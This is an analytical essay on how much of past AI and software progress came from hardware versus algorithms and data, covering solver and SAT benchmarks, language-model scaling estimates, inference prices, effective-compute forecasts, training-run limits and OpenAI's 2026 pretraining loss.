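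Grace considered the estimates optimistic about algorithms, because fields with fast progress attract more attention and are easier to measure. Measured progress can also depend heavily on which problems are chosen. Programs for solving logic problems improved by 5 to 15% per year in competitions, but studies that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits per year while computing power rose ten-thousandfold, and Grace could not tell how much of the record's growth came from hardware.

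### Optimisation software

Solvers are programs that find the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest way to schedule an airline's crews. Researchers can more directly measure how much solvers have improved, because they can run old and new versions on the same computer. Linear programming handles quantities that can take any value. Mixed-integer programming is harder because some quantities must be whole numbers.

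The best-known figure is a 43-million-fold speedup on the production-planning problem in Hanson's table. Solving it would have taken about 82 years in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003.

But this is a single problem, and a new method may happen to suit its structure and do little for others. Larger tests give very different splits:

| Test | Hardware | Algorithms | Hardware's share (logarithmic) |
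|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning problem, 15 years | 1,000× | 43,000× | 39% |
| 1,892 mixed-integer problems, 21 years | 1,500× | about 690,000× | 35% |
| Linear programming, about 20 years | 20× | 9× | 58% |
| Mixed-integer programming, about 20 years | 20× | 50× | 43% |

Hernandez and Brown report that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months on Robert Bixby's test of 1,892 problems. The 690,000× figure follows from that rate, and the 1,500× for hardware is what Moore's law would predict, not a measurement. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar speedup of 780,000× between 1991 and 2015, also excluding gains from faster machines. Bixby ran a company that sold one of these solvers, so he had an interest in showing rapid progress. But he stopped any attempt that reached 30,000 seconds and recorded that as its time, which made the older solvers look faster than they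 were and so understated progress.

The last two rows come from a 2022 study by Thorsten Koch and colleagues, as summarised by Ho and colleagues. Koch's team compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found much smaller gains from algorithms than Bixby had. But a speed-up can be calculated only for problems that both the old and new solvers finish. In one recent set, 62% of the problems had once taken more than 24 hours and now took 104 seconds on average. That is a speed-up of more than 800-fold, but its exact size is unknown.

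*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude.

### A complete test on old and new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did run all four combinations, for a type of logic problem called SAT. A SAT solver looks for a way to make every condition in a list true, or shows that none exists. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), the researchers collected three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 1999 computer and a 2019 one, with 200 problems and 15 minutes for each:

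| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

On average, the new computer alone raised the number of problems solved by 27, and the new solvers alone raised it by 41. Together they raised it by 138, so about half of the gain came from the interaction between them. If we count a problem as solved when at least one solver in the group solved it, new hardware alone added 37, new solvers alone added 37, and combining them added another 37.

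Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. This conclusion is reasonable for the separate effects, but the interaction between hardware and algorithms is at least as large as either effect. The exact numbers also depend on the choice of problems. The team wanted problems that were neither trivial for modern solvers nor hopeless for old ones, and the new solvers on the new computer solved almost all 200.

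The test probably understates hardware progress, because both computers could use only 512 MB of memory per problem and the team left out solvers that use many processors at once.

Some solvers gained much more from the new computer than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which had won a 2019 competition, went from 77 to 195. On the 1999 computer, it solved only four more problems than Grasp. The researchers suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

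They also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, with and without a program that simplifies each problem first. With this step added, Knuth's simplest solver went from solving 6 problems to 4 on the 1999 computer, and from 4 to 45 on the 2019 computer. Differences of one or two problems may be chance, but the step clearly helped little on the slow computer and a great deal on the fast one, much like method B.

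### Chess, Go and the weather

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used historical records instead. They compared the computing power that programs had used with how well the programs performed:

| Field | Effect of 10× the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
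| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | about 0.3°F less error | 73–94% |

Elo points measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. In weather prediction, the average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

For chess, Grace's estimates were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. They aren't directly comparable with Thompson's 88%, which covers all computing power, including what people gained by buying bigger computers. Thompson and colleagues also write that their results for weather reflect both computing power and "the algorithms needed to harness it." Their analysis attributes the gains from a better algorithm to computing power if the algorithm spread along with faster computers, whereas Grace's method would attribute much of those gains to software.

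The share of variation explained is also not a share of the progress. Computing power and algorithms both improved over the decades, so either would correlate strongly with chess ratings. The researchers point out that engineers have tested directly whether computing power helps. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see how much doubling the computing power would improve the forecast. Such tests show that more computing power improves forecasts, but not that it caused the whole trend.

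For chess, hardware's share of the improvement can be roughly estimated. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points. At that rate, the 38% annual growth in computing power used by chess programs would add 28 points per year. Programs gained 37.6 points per year, so computing power would account for about three quarters of the improvement.

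Some evidence also comes from running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. One study found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. Old programs also play much better on modern machines. In Go, a new algorithm brought a sudden jump in 2006, when a search method called Monte Carlo tree search greatly improved the programs. Computing power explains less of the variation in performance in Go than in the other fields.

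### Training an image classifier

Neural networks need a different test, because a better network usually gives better answers rather than the same answers sooner. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, therefore fixed performance at the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network that started the wave of interest in deep learning. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard collection. They trained later networks and counted the training operations each needed to reach the same accuracy.

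By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms accounted for 61% of the combined gain.

EfficientNet, the best network, achieved the 44× gain by needing 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as many operations per pass. But AlexNet had improved very little in the last third of its training. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, its accuracy would have been almost the same and the measured gain would have been 30×. For many of the newer networks, changing the size of the training steps gradually rather than in sudden jumps improved the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

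Counting operations leaves out several other gains, such as those from shorter number formats and from code that uses more of a chip's speed. In a contest to reach a higher accuracy as cheaply as possible, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, much faster than either better hardware or fewer operations could explain.

Hernandez and Brown's measurement starts with AlexNet, so it cannot include the progress that made AlexNet possible. They think this is their biggest omission, because nobody had reached AlexNet's accuracy before and earlier methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to do so.

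The share of progress credited to algorithms also depends on whether they are compared with better chips or with total compute. From 2012 to 2018, compute in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while the measured algorithmic gain was 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, and algorithms account for only a fifth of that on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms brought more progress than better chips, but far less than the total growth in compute, most of which came from developers using more chips for longer.

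#### Easy and hard targets

Old networks can reach a low performance target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem unimportant, but they might never reach a high one, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost everything. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* reports that the choice of target can change the estimated pace of progress in image recognition by about a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown found almost the same pace at two levels of accuracy, but two levels are only weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter.

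Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting a scaling law to many networks at once. They attributed 25 to 70% of the gains to algorithms, 30 to 55% to compute and 10 to 30% to more data. The ranges are wide because this method has two drawbacks, described in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). It requires a lot of good data, which is scarce, and it assumes a formula that is unlikely to be exactly right.

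### Language models and the 22,000× estimate

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, along with each model's size, amount of training text and publication date. They assumed that better methods make a model act as if it were larger and had read more:

effective parameters = parameters × e^(g × years)

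effective tokens = tokens × e^(h × years)

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

The growth rates g and h describe algorithmic progress. If two models are the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, but the newer one has a lower loss, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that accurately predicted the losses of models left out of the fitting.

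The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the total of about 22,000×. Over nine years, the slow end of the interval would give a gain of about 190× and the fast end about 17 million×. The data include no directly observed gain as large as 22,000×.

Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms gives a total of 22 billion, of which compute accounts for 58% on a logarithmic scale and algorithms for 42%. The compute share includes more spending, longer runs and better use of the chips, as well as better and cheaper chips. If price-performance grew 1.3-fold per year, as Barnett estimated for a similar period, it rose about elevenfold in nine years. Better and cheaper chips would then account for 10%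 of the total, and the other three factors for 48%.

The team also calculated Shapley values for pairs of models, averaging over every order in which model size, amount of text and better methods could have changed:

| From | To | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3, 2021 | 81% | 19% |
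| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3, 2021 | 93% | 7% |

Algorithms received 5 to 40% of the credit across all the pairs, less than the 42% from multiplying the trends. The Shapley values divide the fall in perplexity, a measure of how many tokens the model is in effect choosing among, while multiplying the trends divides the logarithm of effective compute. As with methods A and B, this difference in units changes the shares.

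#### What the formula leaves out

The formula Ho and colleagues prefer uses the same exponents, α and β, for every kind of model. It therefore cannot represent methods that scale better than others, which account for most of the gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have brought less progress than hardware in very small training runs. Ho and colleagues did test versions in which the exponents changed over time. These fitted the historical data almost as well, so the data cannot show whether the exponents changed.

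The formula also gives the Transformer a gain of 7.2× (confidence interval 3.3× to 45.7×), compared with the 77× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2017. Ho and colleagues themselves recommend measuring individual innovations through experiments, because better methods and larger models often arrived together in the historical record.

The formula also assumes that all models from the same date use equally good algorithms. However, developers choose how much compute to use, and their choice may depend on how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how this dependence can bias the result in either direction.

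If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most text, the formula attributes too much of their low losses to text and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a company with excellent algorithms may be able to beat its competitors without much text. If such companies use less text, extra text appears to help less than it really does, and the formula overestimates algorithmic progress.

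The size of the error depends on β, which describes how quickly loss falls as the amount of text grows. Experiments with fixed algorithms put β at about 0.37, whereas the historical data gave about 0.04. Suppose better methods lower the loss by 4% in a year. Achieving the same reduction with more text alone would take about 12% more if β is 0.37, but 2.8 times as much if β is 0.04, so the lower value makes the improvement in methods look much larger.

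Whitfill first estimates that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress ninefold, because 0.37 is about nine times 0.04. Dividing the rate by nine means taking the ninth root of the total gain, which would reduce it from 22,000× to about 3×. That seems too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9× gain from changes to the model alone, even in very small training runs.

The two values of β are also not directly comparable. The experiments measured how fast loss approaches a floor, but the formula Ho and colleagues prefer has no floor. Total loss falls more slowly than the gap above the floor, so their formula would give a lower β even without any bias. Whitfill stresses that the ninefold figure is only a first estimate and that the two results could differ for many other reasons.

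In simulations, Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% per year and varied the correlation between the amount of text and the quality of the algorithms. The measured rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much algorithms differ between companies, but the problem affects almost every estimate based on past models. A better test would assign compute or algorithms at random, or use cases in which compute changed for reasons unrelated to the algorithms.

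Anson Ho later called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a newsletter for Epoch AI. He collected estimates of software progress, which includes better data, that ranged from 1.1× to 300× per year. His best guess was about 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×. Ho doubted that new algorithms alone could explain such a rate, because at 10× per year DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models look fairly similar.

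### Speedruns on fixed hardware

In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible, all using eight H100 GPUs and the same text. The record fell from about 45 minutes in 2024 to under two minutes, so training became more than 22 times as fast on the same hardware.

This contest avoids most of the problems with historical data because the hardware, text and target never change. But it measures training time rather than the number of operations, so some of the gain came from code that makes better use of the H100, including its circuits for 8-bit numbers. That part of the gain would be smaller on an older chip, and running the winning program on an A100 would show by how much. Competitors also tune everything for one small model, so their improvements may not carry over to large ones.

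Some improvements from these speedruns do carry over to large-scale training. *AutoData* (2026) notes that one of them, the optimizer Muon, now competes with AdamW there. Muon's advantage may shrink with scale, though, as Wen and colleagues found for the fastest optimizers they compared.

A newer contest based on Karpathy's nanochat also lets competitors change the training text. Switching from one public dataset to another, without changing the model, cut training time by about 27%, a speedup of about 1.4×. The NanoGPT contest excludes gains from data by design.

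#### Two accounts of GPT-2

Even a well-documented comparison can leave the shares unclear when the hardware also changes. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 Karpathy spent to match it in 2024. The post attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware, 3 to using fewer operations and about 2.25 to everything else, mainly better use of the chips. On these figures, hardware accounts for more than half of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

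Byrnes attributed a factor of only 6 to hardware in a later version of the same comparison, in which the cost had fallen to $73. Hardware's contribution could not have shrunk between 2024 and 2026 unless chips had become more expensive to use, so the two estimates are probably based on different prices for the original run or for computing time. Choices like these can change the hardware share from 53% to 28%, even though both estimates start with the same model.

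### Data as a third input

Most of the studies above count better training data as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better data and better algorithms, because either can reduce the amount of text a model needs. In his essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should therefore divide progress into compute, algorithms and data instead of calling everything other than compute algorithmic.

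*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, in which data came out ahead on the simplest reading, used a design close to the four-way comparison. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one public collection of text and one public training recipe, which includes the model's design and settings such as the size of training steps. They then trained models with different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text. This shows how much each part contributes without assuming that all developers had equally good methods in a given year.

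The share credited to data can also depend on the order in which the changes are measured. If new training recipes benefit more from new text than old recipes do, some of the gain comes from combining the two, which a single percentage for data would not show.

The experiments were also fairly small, which could bias the comparison in favour of data, because some model designs gain an advantage with more compute while strict text filtering loses its advantage. All the recipes date from after the invention of the Transformer, so the test excludes the largest known change in model design. The result divides up recent software progress and does not measure hardware's share.

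### The price of a correct answer

Training compute matters most to developers, but users care about the price of a good answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated this price by multiplying the number of tokens that models used in standard tests by the lowest price per token available at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting all the tokens matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can use so many that each answer is expensive.

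The team then estimated how fast the price fell for a given test score, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. To separate technical progress from competition, they looked at open models, which many companies can run and which should therefore sell for close to their cost. Finally, they divided by the fall in hardware prices:

| | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
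|---|---|---|
| Yearly price fall, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Yearly price fall, open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Remaining gain, which they attribute to algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

By this estimate, algorithms account for about 70% of the total price fall for science questions, measured on a logarithmic scale, hardware for 21%, and stronger competition for the rest. For mathematics, competition accounts for more than a third.

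The close agreement between 3.2× and 3.3× is misleading, because the 90% confidence intervals run from about 1.5× to 7×. The result depends even more on which models are included. When the researchers included all open models instead of only the best offers, the gain for science questions was 0.85×, which would mean no progress. They argue that many developers aim for something else, such as speed, rather than a cheap score on one test. That is plausible, but it means that the 3× rate describes the best offers and not open models in general.

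The measured rate of price decline also depends on the test score. Prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of scores on the science questions but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Easy and hard targets in image recognition pose the same problem.

Dividing by the fall in hardware prices assumes that cheaper hardware would have cut costs by the same factor with any algorithm. But mixture-of-experts models gain more than dense ones from chips with plenty of memory, so part of the remaining 3× may depend on better hardware. The hardware factor is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues interpreted a trend of about 30% per year as a 30% annual fall in costs, which gives a factor of 1.43×. If performance per dollar instead rises by 30% per year, the factor is 1.3×, and the gain for science questions becomes 3.5×.

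The correction would work badly with prices from 2026, when chip rents rose. Anyone who assumed that hardware was still getting cheaper would underestimate algorithmic progress, because the higher rents would have offset some of the savings from better algorithms.

The cost of getting the best available answer rose by 3× to 18× per year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. When the cost of running the test stayed the same, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast as they did without that limit. The difference was smaller on the other tests, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without directly raising the cost of each answer.

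*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of algorithmic efficiency into a single rate for a model of future progress. It gives the estimate from inference prices half the weight and the other three a sixth each. The price-based rate of 3.2× per year is close to the 2.7× implied by Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months. This agreement is encouraging, but the studies cover different years, and one holds a test score fixed while the other holds a loss fixed. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so they could agree this closely by chance.

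## What the entanglement does to forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress combine better chips, higher spending and better algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more compute the methods of a reference year would need to match the results of newer methods. If methods have become 100 times as efficient since 2020, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms.

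The inputs multiply, so their growth rates add up once we express them as logarithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1× per year in the training compute of notable models, and their reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 gives 2.1× per year for algorithmic efficiency. If price-performance grew 1.3× per year, as Barnett estimated for a similar period, the sum looks like this:

| Input | Growth per year | Logarithm (base 10) | Share (rounded) |
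|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.3× | 0.11 | 12% |
| More spending, longer runs, better use of chips | 3.2× | 0.50 | 53% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.1× | 0.32 | 34% |
| Effective compute | 8.6× | 0.94 | 100% |

At this rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in 3.2 years. A forecaster who thinks an ability requires a thousand times the effective compute of current models can then predict that it will arrive in 3.2 years.

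Adding up the inputs' contributions correctly accounts for past progress, but using the sum as a forecast also requires an assumption about how each input would change if another slowed down.

### How four models treat algorithms

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train an economically transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. In that model, algorithms improve over time regardless of what happens to chips or spending.

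Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the fixed schedule with a model of research. In the model, people and AI systems search for better algorithms by running experiments, and improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. More compute speeds up the search by allowing more experiments and more AI researchers to run.

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, algorithmic efficiency depends on investment in research. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, is closer to Davidson's model. It combines coding labour and experimental compute in a CES function, the kind Whitfill and Wu used, and adds a term for research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments.

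These models differ in what makes algorithms improve, but all four multiply training compute by a single efficiency factor. In them, a new method therefore saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues criticise this assumption and name *GATE* and the scenario *AI 2027* as forecasts in which efficiency improves smoothly regardless of the level of compute.

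### If training compute stopped growing

If training runs stopped getting larger but developers kept looking for better algorithms, efficiency would still grow 2.1× per year, provided that algorithms improve independently of compute.

But part of the measured growth may come from compute itself. By Gundlach's calculation, the advantage of an unchanged Transformer over LSTMs grows 63% per year because training runs get larger. When compute grows 4.1× per year, this means that efficiency rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35:

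4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.64

New methods then account only for the rest of the measured growth:

2.1 / 1.64 ≈ 1.28

If compute stopped growing, efficiency would rise about 1.3× per year instead of 2.1×. After five years, the total gain would be 3.5× instead of 41×, and a tenfold gain would take over nine years instead of three.

The same assumptions give results for milder slowdowns:

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in effective compute if algorithms are independent | Growth if efficiency also rises as compute^0.35 |
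|---|---|---|
| 4.1× (past trend) | 8.6× | 8.6× |
| 2× | 4.2× | 3.3× |
| 1.3× (better chips, fixed budget) | 2.7× | 1.8× |
| 1× (no growth) | 2.1× | 1.3× |

Both versions match the past trend exactly. Compute grew at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster looking only at the trend cannot tell whether efficiency rose because a year had passed or because compute had quadrupled. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that compute rather than time explains most of the measured progress.

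The 1.3× is only an illustration. It applies one exponent, taken from very small models, to the whole period, although there were no Transformers before 2017. A rough check gives the same rate. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the 11 years, or 1.3× per year.

Forethought gets a higher figure from the first version of their paper. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, or 1.9× per year, compared with every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Progress at fixed compute may therefore consist of long periods of little improvement and a few large jumps. An average of 1.3× or 1.9× per year is little help in predicting when the next jump will come.

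### Counting the same gain twice

A forecaster can also go wrong by measuring algorithms against one reference and compute against another. Suppose the forecaster takes the 8.6× growth in effective compute, which is measured relative to LSTMs, and looks up the resulting loss on a modern Transformer's scaling curve. That curve is already steeper than the LSTM's, so the forecast counts the Transformer's growing advantage twice, once in the efficiency factor and again in the curve.

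With the exponent of 0.35, a tenfold rise in a Transformer's compute is equivalent to a 10^1.35-fold rise in an LSTM's. Annual growth of 8.6× in LSTM terms is therefore only 8.6^(1/1.35), or about 4.9×, in Transformer terms. A forecaster who used the LSTM figure for Transformers would overestimate effective compute by a factor of 16 after five years.

The same mistake can distort models of research. Modellers often estimate research productivity by comparing past research effort with past efficiency gains. If growing compute produced two thirds of those gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, as in the illustration, they will overestimate what research effort achieves by a factor of three.

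### Shares of growth and effects of a change

In the first table, training compute accounts for 66% of the growth in effective compute. But if efficiency rises as compute^0.35, halting the growth of training compute would slow progress by 88% on a logarithmic scale rather than 66%, because much of the growth in the algorithm row would stop too.

The 12% for price-performance is just as hard to interpret. If chips had not improved, some developers might have spent more to compensate, and others might have spent less because each dollar bought so little. Researchers would also have run fewer experiments. An accounting table doesn't show how people would have responded, so we can't use it alone to work out what would have happened without better chips.

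### A slowdown in chips

Suppose chips stop getting cheaper while developers continue to increase their spending. Without the 1.3× yearly gain in price-performance, growth in training compute would fall from 4.1× to about 3.2× per year. Effective compute would then grow 6.6× per year if algorithmic progress is independent of compute, or 6.0× if it depends on compute. In the short run, continued spending would make up for most of the loss.

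The effect is much larger once budgets stop growing. Better chips are then the main source of additional compute, and if chips stop improving too, effective compute grows only 1.3× to 2.1× per year. Forecasts for the 2030s therefore depend more on chip progress than forecasts for the next two years do.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits from energy, chip supply or regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute. They add that such limits would also make some methods harder to discover. The illustration leaves out this effect and the slower pace of experiments. It also leaves out an effect in the opposite direction, because researchers might put more work into methods for training runs of a fixed size if they no longer expected larger ones.

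### Limits on training runs

Some policy proposals would slow AI development by limiting the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one such proposal discussed by Forethought, recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so better algorithms would gradually make the limit ineffective. Partly for this reason, it would also restrict research on algorithms, though it acknowledges that such a ban would be controversial and normally a bad idea.

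The case for a ban depends heavily on how fast training efficiency improves. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with much less. A developer under the limit would have to make training 100 times as efficient to match a run of 10^26 FLOP. This would take a little over four years if efficiency improved 3× per year, but almost 19 years at 1.28× per year.

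Forethought concludes that if most past gains depended on scale, limiting training runs would work better than people had thought, and there would be less need to ban research. However, I would not rely on the 19-year figure.

The figure covers pretraining only, and a single new idea could shorten the wait. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though each answer takes more compute. Another gain of that size would cut the hundredfold gap to tenfold.

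Another proposal, *AI 2040*, would slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to notice. If a method only matches current ones at 10^26 FLOP but its advantage grows as compute^0.35, it would be about 126 times as efficient at 10^32 FLOP and hard for researchers to miss.

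Forethought calls the past record moderate evidence for this conclusion. It depends on future methods resembling past ones, which is uncertain for reinforcement learning.

### Acceleration through software alone

Forethought explains how scale-dependent algorithms could either lower or raise the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress without new chips.

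The argument that progress is less likely to accelerate at fixed compute starts from past data. If efficiency doubled every 13 months at fixed compute instead of every 7 or 8, research alone achieved less than it seemed to, and we should expect less from it in future. In a simple model, progress builds on itself and accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Suppose past data seem to show 1.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. If growing compute was responsible for two thirds of them, research effort produced only 0.5, and progress at fixed compute would slow down.

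The argument for "more likely" is that the past may be a poor guide. Each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms useful, and the next set could be much richer than the last. If AI researchers began an intensive search when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, they might find many methods that are useless at 10^27. Forethought offers some loose analogies. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can, and organising 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organising ten.

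The first argument is stronger because it gives a reason to expect slower progress, while the second mostly adds uncertainty, since the next set of algorithms could also be poorer than the last. But someone who considered a software explosion very unlikely because of the historical record should still become less confident in that view. Timing would matter too, because just after a large expansion of compute, researchers would have had little time to explore the methods it had made worthwhile.

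### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Forecasters could test these ideas on new data in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company measures the loss on a part of its own code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major new results in mathematics.

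*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts this ratio at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

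Steady growth in effective compute should have had the opposite effect, because each year's growth removes the same share of the remaining gap above the floor, so the gap shrinks by less each year.

We can roughly estimate how much effective compute the two periods required. Assume that loss follows the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured, with an exponent of 0.093, and that the floor is either zero or 0.4:

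| | No floor | Floor of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One year at the slow rate, from 0.90 | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| One year at the fast rate, from 0.80 | 10× | about 200× |

OpenAI does not know the floor for its data, and the curve comes from tiny models trained on web text, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that both the slow period and the fast one were unusual. In Transformer terms, the historical trend in effective compute was about 4.9× per year, and OpenAI's pretraining seems to have advanced far more slowly than that before 2026.

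#### Delayed research and unused compute

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a flood of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, so the company expects automation to matter more in future.

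In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests how those investments could have produced gains all at once. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. In about March 2026, the company finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. It then used the spare compute to train larger models in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for a larger training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

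This explanation does not require faster underlying progress. At 4.9× per year, two years of delayed growth would be 24×. On the illustrative curve, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 6× with no floor and 34× with a floor of 0.4, so a backlog could explain most or all of the drop. The timing also fits. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

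If gw is right, it would be especially hard to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. The new methods had little effect on released models until OpenAI trained with them at scale, and the extra chips would have achieved less with the old methods.

#### Problems with the measurement

The curve's shape could also be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, though Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the result. OpenAI has acknowledged that it tests the models on only a small amount of text.

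A change of tokenizer may have affected the early part of the curve. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Loss is averaged per token, so if the new tokens contain more text, each is harder to predict and the loss looks worse. If tokens became 5% longer, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.861 in the old tokens, and progress after GPT-4 would have been much faster than it looks. The tokenizer change could explain some of the slow period, but not the drop in 2026 if the later models all share a tokenizer.

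Developers could avoid the problem by reporting loss per byte of text, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested. Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer. The model reached 0.819, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can therefore compare their models directly, but one model isn't enough to measure the trend.

The choice of text is another possible problem. If a company trains its models on more code, they will get better at predicting code, even if they improve less at everything else.

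### What pretraining loss misses

If OpenAI's base models had suddenly started improving so much faster, we might expect a similar jump in what its models can do. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows such a jump at that time. In a research note from December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes.

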